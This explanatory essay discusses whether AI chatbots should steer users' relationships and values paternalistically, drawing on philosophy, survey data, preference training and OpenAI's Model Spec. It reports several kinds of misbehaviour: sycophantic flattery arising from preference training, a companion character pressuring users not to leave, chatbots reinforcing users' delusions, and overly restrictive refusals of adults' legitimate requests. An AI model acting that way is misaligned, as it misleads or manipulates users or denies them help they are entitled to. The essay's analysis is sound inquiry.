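# Should AI systems shape people's relationships and values for their own good?

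## What paternalism is, and how a chatbot can influence its users

Paternalism means interfering with or steering people without their consent, for their own good. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in connection with the state (seat-belt laws, bans on drugs) and with medicine, where a doctor may keep bad news from a patient. It is now also an issue for AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people ask them about their partners, quarrels and loneliness, and someone has to decide how the chatbots answer. A company could train its chatbot to give users what they ask for, or to push them toward what the company thinks is good for them, which may include disagreement or delay they didn't ask for.

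### How many people bring personal matters to chatbots

Most US adults do not use chatbots for emotional support or companionship. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which about half used chatbots and one in ten used them for emotional support. Only 4% used them for companionship, according to Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which draws on the same survey. Use for emotional support was much more common among younger adults, at 20% of those under 30 compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over (Pew, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

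The polling firm YouGov got higher numbers in April. Its *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 adult citizens, found that 25% had asked AI for advice on a personal matter, 14% had talked with it for companionship and 6% had used it for therapy. Method probably explains more of the gap on companionship (14% against Pew's 4%) than any change between February and April does. YouGov asked whether people had ever used AI for each task, which counts anyone who tried it once. It also polled a panel of volunteers and asked only about two-thirds of them about any given task.

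Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a survey that YouGov ran in May, classes 27% of internet-using adults as "AI companion users", a broad category that includes anyone who used a chatbot to amuse themselves. Of this group, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, or about 8% of internet-using adults. In the past six months, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, a companion app (a product whose AI character plays the friend, partner or confidant). Much of this companion use therefore probably happens on general-purpose assistants not designed as companions.

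In June, 39% of US adults thought that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% thought the reverse, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). Among adults under 30, who use chatbots most for emotional support, 49% expected more hurt than help. These opinions suggest that many users would not be surprised to hear that their own habit is bad for them, though they are not evidence of how chatbots actually affect people.

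In an invented example, one such user asks an assistant every evening whether her partner's late replies mean that he is losing interest. She describes the day's messages, the assistant tells her that people get busy and that he sounds fond of her, and she feels better until the next evening. Nobody is in danger. The assistant has only her account to go on, and it may or may not have a record of the earlier evenings. It could reassure her again, tell her that reply times are weak evidence either way, point out that she has asked nine evenings in a row, or suggest that she ask him. The following sections refer to this as the reassurance case and cover what the assistant should do in it according to each of four positions.

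### Paternalism and its neighbours

Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, analyses the concept by three conditions. X acts paternalistically toward Y by doing Z when:

- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- X does it without Y's consent;
- X does it only because X believes that it will make Y better off, or in some way promote Y's interests or values.

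All of these are hard to apply when X is a company and Z is the behaviour of a chatbot. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, among the clear cases of interference with liberty, and a chatbot can do both even though it cannot physically restrain anyone. *Internal and External Paternalism*, a philosophical paper on the scope of the concept, uses a wider definition that also covers interference with a person's decision-making. Under that definition, an assistant that keeps deflecting the nightly question might qualify, even though the user can close the window at any time.

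Acting without someone's consent is different from overriding her refusal. A person who doesn't know that another party is steering her has neither agreed nor refused, and chatbot users are usually in that position. They have accepted some terms of service, but that is hardly consent to a company trying to change their habits.

The word "only" in the condition about motives is the hardest part to apply. A company that makes its chatbot discourage all-night conversations may want both to protect its users and to avoid lawsuits. Dworkin asks whether the condition is too strong. For companies, it seems more useful to look at the justification they give, and to treat a measure as paternalistic when they defend it as being for the user's own good.

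Paternalism is similar to several other ways of influencing people, and an example shows the differences. Ana, drunk and crying at two in the morning, wants to phone the man who left her, and her friend Ben thinks she will regret it. If Ben tells her so, gives his reasons and lets her keep the phone, he is giving honest advice. If he puts the phone on to charge in the hall, where she can fetch it but may not bother, that is a nudge. If he takes the phone because the choice may not really be hers in that state, and returns it at breakfast so that she can call once she is sober, that is soft paternalism. If she has thought it over by breakfast and he still keeps the phone because he is sure the call will hurt her, that is hard paternalism. If he invents a story that the man has been laughing about her, or sulks until she gives up, he is manipulating her.

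The standard example of soft and hard paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and no one there can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist stops him to find out whether he knows about the damage, and lets him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to hold him back even then. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, draws the line slightly differently. For his soft paternalist, restricting an action can be justified only when the person did not choose it in a substantially voluntary way. Dworkin's version seems to allow interference only long enough to check what the person knows. Arneson's could also allow keeping hold of the phone until Ana is sober, and a distressed person who talks to an assistant every night will often be more like Ana than like the man on the bridge.

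"Nudge" is Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's term for a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters what people do, while forbidding nothing and leaving economic incentives much as they were. A cafeteria that puts the fruit at eye level is nudging. Sunstein and Thaler call their programme "libertarian paternalism", but Dworkin doubts that much of it is paternalism. A warning label on a cigarette packet interferes with nobody's liberty, and he thinks one could replace "paternalism" with "benevolence" in their account without losing anything important. He takes seriously the objections that people often do not notice nudges and that many nudges exploit lapses in reasoning, such as the habit of sticking with whatever is already in place. But nudges may not need to be secret to work. He cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well after people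 learned that someone had chosen it for its effect.

Manipulation has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the proposed definitions into those based on bypassing a person's reason, on trickery, and on pressure short of coercion. Ben's invented story is trickery and his sulking is pressure, and the two have so little in common that theorists struggle to cover both with one definition. Many people think of manipulation as hidden influence, which fits the lie well enough but not nagging or guilt trips, which people usually notice as they happen. A companion character that acts hurt whenever its user says goodnight would be using open pressure.

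Manipulation can also be paternalistic, as Ben's lie is, because he tells it for Ana's sake. Dworkin treats benevolent lies as wrong unless something outweighs the wrong.

### What counts as a person's good

Anyone who steers people for their own good needs some idea of what that good is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard kinds of theory:

- Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Anything else, friendship included, benefits a person only by way of the pleasure it brings.
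- Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want, in fact and not just in their own belief. Some give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, and some ask what a person would want if fully informed.
- Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people over and above any pleasure or satisfied desire that comes with them.

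A widower might talk to a companion app for two hours every night, enjoy it, and have no complaints, though he has let his old friends drift away.

Julian De Freitas, who studies people's relations with AI at Harvard Business School, said in Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* that people feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot. This effect holds up over a week of use, but they do not start the next day any less lonely. A hedonist would approve of this nightly relief if the widower had nothing better available, but not if the app had crowded out friends who would have made him happier over the years. De Freitas thought the finding worth celebrating, while Greg Epstein, humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, took it in the same conversation as a sign of addictive technology.

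For a desire theorist, the widower's well-being depends on whether he gets what he wants. If he wants a pleasant evening and a voice in the house, he has them. But if he wants someone to care about him, and the software does not care, he only feels as if he has what he wants. In the survey by Elon University, 36% of AI companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being. Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine illustrates the same difference between getting what you want and feeling as if you had. A person who wants to write a great novel does not get what they want from a machine that gives them a perfect illusion of writing one.

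An objective-list theorist who puts friendship between people on the list will conclude that the widower lacks something good for him, whether or not he misses it. Critics find this elitist. One reply is that an item on the list benefits a person only if they also enjoy it or want it. On that version, the friends he no longer cares to see would benefit him less.

Whether the app should do anything about it is a separate question from these verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being points out that someone can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still reject all paternalistic interference.

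The disagreement matters once a company wants to measure its users' good. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for chatbots optimised for long-term well-being, does not commit to any one philosophical doctrine and suggests tracking outcomes such as reduced regret and sustained progress toward goals. That seems reasonable where the theories agree, but they disagree about the widower. If he regrets nothing, the app will get a perfect score on regret, and an objective-list theorist will say that regret was the wrong thing to measure.

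### What an answer can do to the person who reads it

In the reassurance case, the assistant can inform the user, for instance by telling her that reply times are a poor guide to affection. It can change a decision, such as her plan to confront her partner tonight. Or it can change what she values, so that after some months of these conversations she measures love by how quickly her partner replies, or wants certainty from a partner more than she used to. This last effect, value-shaping, is the hardest to spot because it may not be visible in any single answer.

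In *Identity Threat*, Cholbi gives a reason for treating these effects differently. Tina wants her younger sister Ursula to attend the more demanding of two universities. She could post Ursula's application to the less demanding one too late, exaggerate the nightlife near the more demanding one, or throw away the less demanding one's brochures and change the subject whenever it comes up, so that Ursula hardly considers it. All three plans lead to the same university, but Cholbi thinks Ursula has least reason to resent the late application and most reason to resent the missing brochures. Posting the application late only blocks a choice Ursula has already made. Exaggerating the nightlife interferes with how she compares her options, and discarding the brochures interferes with which options she can take seriously at all. Cholbi argues that this last power is the closest to who a person is,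 because it determines what they are able to care about.

An assistant that never mentions asking the partner directly may have much the same effect as the missing brochures, although, unlike in Tina's case, perhaps nobody intended it. An assistant can shape users' values without anyone acting paternalistically. A company that discovers this has to decide whether to correct it, and correcting it would be a deliberate influence on what the user cares about.

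### Where the designer can act

The designer (the company that trains the model or builds the product) can influence a user through preference training, written rules of behaviour, the persona or instructions of a particular product, and the product features that surround the model.

Preference training works as follows. People look at two answers to the same message and pick the better one. From a large number of such picks the developers fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the usual set-up the scores have to predict the picks by the formula

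$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean a coin toss, a lead of one point means that raters should pick A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that it produces higher-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known form of this.

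Written rules are documents in which a company describes how its models should behave, for example when to disagree with a user or what to do when someone seems distressed. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one. These documents affect a model's behavior only when someone uses them, for example by having raters or another model grade answers against them during training.

The persona comes later, often from a different company. A business that builds a product on someone else's model writes instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that the user normally never sees. The same model can be a brisk tutor in one app and an adoring girlfriend in another. Users can also shape the persona. In an Elon University survey, 28% of AI companion users had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them.

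Product features can influence users without changing how the model answers. An app can remind its user to take a break after a long session, or switch the conversation to another model when software detects signs of distress. A reminder that the user can dismiss is a nudge. Switching is harder to classify. If the app announces the switch, it resembles a shop assistant fetching a colleague. If the app switches silently, the user keeps confiding in what she thinks is the same model, without having had a chance to consent.

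Of the four, preference training has drawn the most criticism, because it tends to reward the answer that pleases now. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the nightly question. One says that he is surely just busy and clearly cares about her. The other says that nobody can tell from reply times, and asks whether she has talked to him about it. Many raters will find the first one kinder and pick it. The score depends only on that choice, made right after reading, and not on whether she worries less or asks again on the following evenings. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, because the outcomes that matter arrive late and seldom and are hard to trace to any particular answer, so training follows the more plentiful signal. They add that usage-based pricing and retention targets also reward keeping a conversation going, even when a shorter one would serve the user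 better. They argue that the result is an assistant that acts only as a compliant concierge, even with people who could do with a coach.

This argument is about incentives, and experiments would have to measure how much the resulting sycophancy (agreement or approval that the evidence does not justify) harms users. The formula also does not require flattery. A company could instruct its raters to prefer candour, or ask users a month later which answers had helped, and the same procedure would then push the model towards those answers. But any company that trains on preferences has to decide whose preferences count and when to ask for them.

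So every setting of the four influences the user. Defenders of nudges emphasize a similar point about cafeterias, where the food has to go somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation responds with the example of a man on a packed subway train who is on his way to a job interview. He is bound to bump into people, and he takes advantage of this to shove a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse the shove. Similarly, the assistant will affect the woman in the reassurance case whatever it answers, but this does not give its designer general permission to choose the effect. The four positions disagree about whether a designer can have such permission, and on what terms.

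## The case for leaving the choice to the user

Anti-paternalists hold that a company has no right to steer competent adults for their own good, even if it is right about what that good is. Its AI assistant may still inform, disagree and advise, as long as the user decides what to do. Several arguments lead to this position, and because they rest on different assumptions, evidence that weakens one may not weaken another.

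### Mill on knowledge and practice

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues for leaving people alone in matters that mainly concern themselves, partly because ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, and which they may misapply even when right. Mill thought that when the public interferes with someone's private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

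This applies well to a chatbot. In the reassurance case, the woman knows how her partner sounds on the phone and how he behaved before the late replies began, while the assistant has only a few lines she typed while worried. If it decides that she is insecure and tries to cure her, it may be teaching her to ignore good evidence that he is about to leave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the same general point, that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation.

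But an assistant with access to old conversations might know some things better than she does, such as that on sixty of the past ninety evenings she has asked whether her partner still loves her, and that he turned out to be busy every time. A company can also compare thousands of people with the same habit, which she can't. So Mill's argument from knowledge supports giving her the last word on whether he loves her, but it is much weaker on how asking so often affects her.

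Mill's other argument is that choosing is good for people. Judgement and self-control develop with use, as muscles do, and people who let others plan their lives get no practice. Steering therefore deprives people of practice even when it leads to the right decision. But obeying them can do the same, since a user who asks an assistant to decide everything exercises her judgement no more than one whom it steers. Taken by itself, this argument could even support an assistant that refuses such requests for the user's own good, which is a paternalistic reason.

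Mill thought that bystanders could reason and plead with a person, and press considerations on him that he did not want to hear, as long as he made the final decision. Mill would therefore not have objected to an assistant that volunteers an unwelcome truth.

### Feinberg on sovereignty

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg compares a person to a sovereign state. A country does not lose its independence by governing itself badly, and a neighbour may not take over its provinces just because it would govern them better. Feinberg argues that people are likewise entitled to make foolish decisions about their own lives, if they make them voluntarily.

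Mill's argument from knowledge will become much weaker if AI systems get very good at predicting which relationships will last, but Feinberg's will not, because it does not depend on who is more likely to be right.

It also seems to prove too much, since the comparison with a sovereign state may not persuade many people to stand by when someone is about to ruin her life for a trivial reason. Feinberg answers by making the standard of voluntariness depend on the stakes. The more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more certain others are entitled to be that it is informed, calm and free of pressure before they have to respect it. He therefore accepts soft paternalism and rejects hard paternalism. The stakes of one evening's question about late replies are tiny, so the standard is low and the assistant should simply answer. But a habit of two hundred such evenings may have much higher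 stakes, and testing each choice separately will miss them.

### Cholbi on disrespect

Cholbi argues that paternalism is disrespectful even when it succeeds. Following the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, he says that paternalists substitute their own judgement for someone else's. In his example, Tina tricks her sister Ursula into attending the more demanding university. Ursula may readily admit that Tina knows more about universities, but she is unlikely to accept that this entitles Tina to guide her choices. She can be glad that she went and still resent the trick.

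Cholbi accepts that paternalism may be justified if the benefit is large enough to outweigh the disrespect. But in his ranking of Tina's three plans, keeping someone from seeing an option is worse than blocking a choice she has already made, and other interventions can be compared in the same way.

By this ranking, a chatbot that limited users to one relationship question per evening would be less disrespectful than one that quietly stopped mentioning certain options, even though the limit would annoy users much more. The limit stops a user from doing something she has chosen to do, whereas the omission affects what she can choose at all.

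Competent adults may also reasonably resent a general safeguard, because they have to live with a restriction designed for people less competent than they are. One could object that a company cannot insult people it knows nothing about, since a rule for all users does not judge any of them in particular. This seems partly right, as a general safeguard is less personal than Tina's scheme.

### One mistake, repeated

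A friend with a mistaken idea of a good relationship misleads a handful of people, but ChatGPT talks with hundreds of millions. Suppose 100 million people ask for advice about their partners, and any adviser has a 10% chance of being wrong about what is good for a couple. If each person asks a different friend, and the friends' mistakes are independent, 10 million people will get bad advice, give or take a few thousand. If they all ask one model built on a single idea of what is good for a couple, the expected number is still 10 million, but there is a 90% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10% chance that everybody does.

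So scale makes the mistakes all happen together, without increasing their expected number. The contrast with real friends is smaller in practice, because they share a culture and often make the same mistakes. A mistake that everyone shares is hard to notice. Mill wanted people to try different ways of living partly so that others could see which of them worked, and they can't see that if one assistant gives every couple the same advice.

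Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) give some reason to expect such uniformity. In *Autonomy by Design*, they cite studies in which ChatGPT's answers tended to match American norms and values. They think users from other cultures are especially likely to absorb values that do not fit who they are, but they infer this risk from other findings and have not measured it.

OpenAI uses a version of the argument from scale. It writes that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society.

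However, a hands-off policy operates at the same scale. If letting anxious people ask for reassurance every night is a mistake, a hands-off model repeats it millions of times. A company can also correct one model faster than anyone could correct a million friends. Scale is a reason for caution, variety and settings that users can change under any policy, but it does not show that leaving people alone is the safest choice.

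### What long use could do to autonomy

All these arguments assume a person who can run her own life and whose values are her own. Buijsman and colleagues define autonomy by these two conditions, which they call competence and authenticity. Competence covers abilities such as planning, self-control and emotional regulation. Authenticity requires that the values a person acts on are her own and do not come from distortion or illegitimate outside influence. Their paper is mainly about professionals, such as doctors and financial advisers, who use AI to make decisions at work, so applying the definition to love and friendship requires extrapolation.

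People can lose skills when they stop practising. In one study, students gave better feedback on each other's work when an AI tool prompted them. Once the researchers removed the tool, the feedback became shorter and more generic. The researchers did not follow the students for long, so the study is better evidence of dependence than of lost skill. Some users of Replika, a companion app, reported that they could no longer go for a walk without it or that they used it in place of social contact. These reports do not show how common such dependence is, or whether these users were already withdrawing from other people.

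In the reassurance case, the woman would risk losing her ability to get through an uncertain evening, to raise an awkward subject with her partner, and to tell when to trust the tool. Buijsman and colleagues point out that AI systems usually give no sign when they are failing. A comforting answer based on one side of a story reads as smoothly as a well-founded one. Buijsman and colleagues also recommend building in "defeaters", information that gives the user a reason to doubt an output. For example, the assistant could tell the woman that it has heard only her account, which any anti-paternalist should welcome.

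People who favor leaving the choice to the user do not treat every loss of skill as a problem, since a programmer who gets rusty at writing code alone may produce better software with AI. They consider losing control over one's decisions and values much worse.

Authenticity is harder to define, because people's values often change and philosophers disagree about which changes count as authentic. Buijsman and colleagues suggest a minimum condition, which is that the person must be able to become aware of the change, since otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. Their best evidence that people may not notice is an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant biased towards one side. Those participants were more likely to take the assistant's side, both in their writing and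 when giving their opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it contradicted that opinion.

The study tested whether a single writing task changed people's opinions about social media, which is far from testing whether a year of evening conversations changes what someone wants from a marriage. Still, the result makes it plausible that an assistant could change what people value without their noticing. That is a reason for companies not to do so on purpose. It is equally a reason to worry about companies that do it by accident, and anti-paternalists need to address those cases too.

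### How OpenAI puts the position into practice

The February 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's written rules for its models, is openly anti-paternalist. It ranks instructions by authority, and "guidelines" rank lowest. A user can override these without mentioning them. For example, anyone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. OpenAI puts as many instructions as possible at this level to "maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic". The assistant may think about a user's long-term goals but may not pursue goals that she has neither stated nor implied. If she is having trouble with a colleague, it can suggest what to say, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

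Even this version allows more restrictions than Mill, who would limit people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. OpenAI also wanted to prevent serious harm to the users themselves. For example, it said a model should not provide instructions for self-harm.

OpenAI's August 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* says that when a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think the decision through, by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons, rather than give her an answer. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes almost the same question as a worked example. In the approved reply, the assistant tells the user that only she can decide and asks her when her feelings started to change. In the rejected reply, it tells her that merely asking the question means the relationship is over.

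The rejected reply is terrible advice because it draws a huge conclusion from a single sentence. But OpenAI's stated objection is that it answers the question for the user, which is odd as an anti-paternalist objection because she asked for an opinion. If the assistant withholds one because she will be better off working it out herself, it is overriding her request for her own good. Mill's bystander could tell her what he thought and leave the decision to her. Since the assistant knows so little, it would be more consistent to ask questions first and then, if she still wants an opinion, give an honest and suitably uncertain one.

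Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, applied the position to adults in general on 14 October 2025. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no such problems (post reproduced in part in HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT's mental health safeguards*). He announced looser restrictions, including erotica for verified adults, under the principle of treating adult users like adults. His reasoning resembles the complaint about disrespect, since OpenAI had restricted people who had given it no reason to.

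OpenAI tightened other rules in the same month. For a model update on 3 October, it created new tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. On 27 October it added a section, "Respect real-world ties", to the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It also bars the assistant from any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for meaningful relationships with people. Neither users nor outside developers can override the section, because it belongs to the "root" level.

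The word "desire" makes this a strong rule. A widower who wants a companion to replace his old friends cannot have one from ChatGPT, however informed, considered and voluntary his choice is. That looks like hard paternalism. OpenAI could defend itself with a point Shiffrin has made about contracts, that refusing to take part in something for your own reasons is different from overruling another person's judgement. A tattooist who won't tattoo faces need not think his customers are incompetent. The widower can also go to another app. But OpenAI justifies the rule by appealing to the user's own connections with other people, so this defence only partly works.

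Later changes to the Model Spec kept both tendencies. In its 2026 post about the Spec, OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". That requires someone to decide which hours are beneficial. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's announcements, the newest version, dated 29 October 2026, was reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Agency and care will often lead to the same answer. In the widower's case they probably would not, and the list does not settle which should take priority.

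These documents describe what OpenAI wants, and its models follow them imperfectly. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested the company's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec, with another OpenAI model as the grader. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts do not reflect how important or common each situation is. Each prompt is also a short conversation, so the scores provide very little evidence about what happens to someone who uses a model every evening.

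### "Every default steers"

Thaler and Sunstein's main objection to this case is that neutrality is impossible. *Nudge* (2008) describes the options of a school cafeteria director. She could arrange the food to make the students best off, to maximise profit, or at random. She could also try to respect the students' preferences by giving them what they would choose on their own. But what they choose depends on where she puts the food, so there may be no such thing as what they would choose on their own.

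An assistant has the same problem, since it has to say something to the woman in the reassurance case. If it comforts her, she may conclude that she wanted comfort. Designers don't fully control this influence. Reservoir Samples' *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from OpenAI, describes model behaviour as a mixture of explicit design decisions and how those decisions generalise, sometimes in unintended ways.

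AI systems can't avoid influencing their users. The usual reply is that this doesn't justify influencing them deliberately, just as unavoidable jostling on a subway train doesn't justify shoving someone. That reply is correct, but it doesn't tell designers how to choose a default.

OpenAI offers a partial answer by describing a default as a best guess at what the user wants when she has not said. The guess still influences her, but it is about what her goals are, not what they should be, and she can correct it. If she has no settled goal, the assistant can ask. In the Model Spec's approved reply to a user who feels lonely, the assistant offers to talk and asks what would help most.

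This reply does not fully answer Thaler and Sunstein. Asking users what they want also influences them, and most people seeking comfort don't want to fill in a questionnaire first. If a company learns that a default makes many people more anxious and keeps it anyway, it can no longer call the effect an accident. An anti-paternalist can still consistently demand that users be able to see and change how a system influences them, without claiming that any answer is neutral.

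### Wants that the product produced

A second, deeper objection is that a user may want something only because the product got her used to it. Perhaps the woman never needed nightly reassurance until an assistant began to supply it. If so, a company that respects her choice, as anti-paternalists ask, is respecting the result of its own influence, and may be making money from it.

Soft paternalism answers part of this. It permits intervention when ignorance, distress, immaturity or pressure makes a choice less than voluntary, and this will sometimes be true of choices based on desires that a product created. A user who thinks the assistant has good grounds for reassuring her is mistaken about a fact, and the assistant can correct her. If she has not noticed her habit, the assistant can point it out. Doing so fits the awareness condition that Buijsman and colleagues propose, because she can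 then judge the change for herself. A character that pleads with its user not to leave is pressuring her, and the designer can remove the pleading.

Removing design meant to hook people is not paternalism towards the user, because the company is restraining itself and doesn't need a theory of what is good for them. This is probably the best anti-paternalist answer to the objection. It works better before people become attached than afterwards, as OpenAI found when it withdrew GPT-4o, which some users had grown very fond of.

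The hard case is the woman who still wants the reassurance even though she understands that the assistant is guessing, has noticed that she asks every night, and suspects that she picked up the habit from the product. Soft paternalists have to leave her alone. The product may also have shaped her judgement of the habit, as a critic will say, but parents, friends and novels also influence people and shape how they judge that influence. If every want with an outside cause were suspect, nobody would be entitled to choose anything, so the critic needs a test that separates bad influences from ordinary ones. Anthropic's constitution, a document comparable to the Model Spec, appeals to what people would endorse on reflection.

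Soft paternalism is also easy to apply too broadly. A company that wants to intervene can describe almost any user as distressed, since people seldom talk to a chatbot about their relationships when they are happy. Unless ordinary sadness is ruled out as a reason to intervene, soft paternalism will permit nearly everything that hard paternalism does.

Mill excluded children from his principle, and nearly all anti-paternalists make the same exception, because a child's judgement is still developing. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the assistant should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with them, refuse to help them conceal harm, and encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults when there are credible risks. An update in August 2026 clarified what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers.

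This exception is easy to justify, but it does little to answer the objection about wants that the product created. Age is a rough measure of maturity, and the assistant may not know the user's age. More importantly, adults, like teenagers, can pick up habits from a product. A rule that protects people only until they turn 18 also leaves them with any wants they acquired earlier.

### What the assistant should do in the reassurance case

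On the anti-paternalist view, the assistant should answer the woman's question honestly. Late replies are weak evidence either way, and the assistant has only her account of the relationship. It should not tell her that he surely still loves her, because it doesn't know that. Its reason for withholding that reassurance is honesty, not a plan to make her more resilient. If she says she knows it can't be certain and just wants some kind words, it can be kind without making anything up.

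If the assistant has a record of the earlier evenings, it may mention once that she has asked nine nights in a row and that she could ask him directly, since she might want to know both. If she replies that she has noticed and doesn't want to discuss it, the assistant should drop the subject unless something changes. It should not become a little colder each night to wean her off the habit, or pretend to have less to say than it does. If she asks what it would do in her place, it should tell her and give its reasons.

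If she says she hates checking his messages and wants to stop, the assistant can help her. It can even decline to reassure her on later evenings if she has asked it to, because she has set the goal and consented to the means. If she never says this, the assistant should keep answering, even if she goes on asking for months.

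## The case for training assistants for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues think people like the woman in the reassurance case should at least have an alternative to an assistant that just keeps answering. In their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that is trained and evaluated for long-term well-being, meaning how a person's life goes over weeks and years. They would keep ordinary preference training for jobs such as coding and summarising, where users can judge the result straight away.

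Supporters of training assistants for long-term well-being compare such an assistant to the people we trust with personal problems. A therapist does not accept every story a client tells, a mentor does not praise every idea, and a parent does not give a child candy on every request. The parent is a poor model for an assistant that advises adults, since even Mill, who opposed paternalism towards adults, allowed it towards children. The therapist is a better model because the client chose to come, knows roughly what therapists do, and can leave.

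### What goes wrong with next-turn ratings

Anderson and colleagues think that rewarding whatever soothes users in the moment trains models to express sympathy by agreeing. A friend can take seriously the woman's worry that her partner is losing interest without agreeing that he is or assuring her that he isn't. A rater in a hurry may not score that kind of response above one that simply agrees with her or reassures her.

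Researchers at Google also worry about the credit-assignment problem. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) add that the methods social scientists use to study long-term effects, such as diaries and surveys that follow the same people for months, are hard to scale up and usually produce results after a company has built the model.

Their paper also has a warning from the history of recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or post. Early systems maximised clicks and views. When platforms saw that clicks were a bad guide to what people valued, many switched to longer-term measures, mostly retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. But addicted users also keep coming back, so a longer horizon does not help much if the company measures the wrong thing.

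Tests that look at one session at a time have a related weakness. Each of the woman's evenings would pass, since there is nothing wrong with telling someone once that people get busy. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of much worse cases, in which users developed delusions over days or weeks of conversation. In one, the user asked for sanity checks and admitted to mounting stress, and the chatbot worked both into the story it was telling him. Press reports can't establish how often this happens, or whether these people would have become ill anyway, but they make it plausible that a series of acceptable-looking answers can go badly wrong.

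Ratings also leave out everyone except the user. The partner with the late replies doesn't get to rate the advice, even though it affects him. A model may also agree more readily with some groups of users than with others, which no individual rating would reveal.

Finally, Anderson and colleagues criticize the concierge role that current assistants play for everybody. Users complained when ChatGPT flattered them and again when its replacement seemed cold. Anderson and colleagues take these complaints as evidence that no single manner suits everything people use assistants for. They also cite experiments in which sycophantic models made people more dependent and less considerate of others.

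### Concierge, collaborator and coach

They propose letting users choose between three roles. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges her when it matters. The product should explain in plain language what changes with each role, including when the assistant will disagree and how it will handle risky requests. When the assistant pushes back, it should briefly give a reason based on the evidence or the user's stated goals, without moralising. She can overrule it, change the goal or switch roles at any time.

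An assistant in a well-being mode would also look for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, lost sleep, or a habit of asking it about ordinary decisions. It would respond in stages. It might first slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants it to take a different role, and only later make stronger suggestions or refer the user to outside help.

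On the tenth evening, a coach might remind the woman that she once said she wanted to feel secure with this man, point out that ten evenings of guesses have not achieved that, and ask what stops her from talking to him. If she says she just wants some comfort tonight, the coach comforts her. An anti-paternalist assistant could do nearly all of this once, but the coach may raise the matter again next week, because its developers trained it to do so in the expectation that people would be better off.

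### Where the training signal could come from

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways of training for outcomes that arrive late. The easiest is to score each answer for features that psychologists have linked to well-being. From a single answer, a grader can check whether it helps the user live with an ambiguous situation instead of resolving it too early, invites her to consider the other person's point of view, and keeps support separate from endorsement. Someone still has to show that such answers improve people's lives. Even if people who tolerate uncertainty well are happier on average, a chatbot may not make a worried person happier by refusing to settle the question for her.

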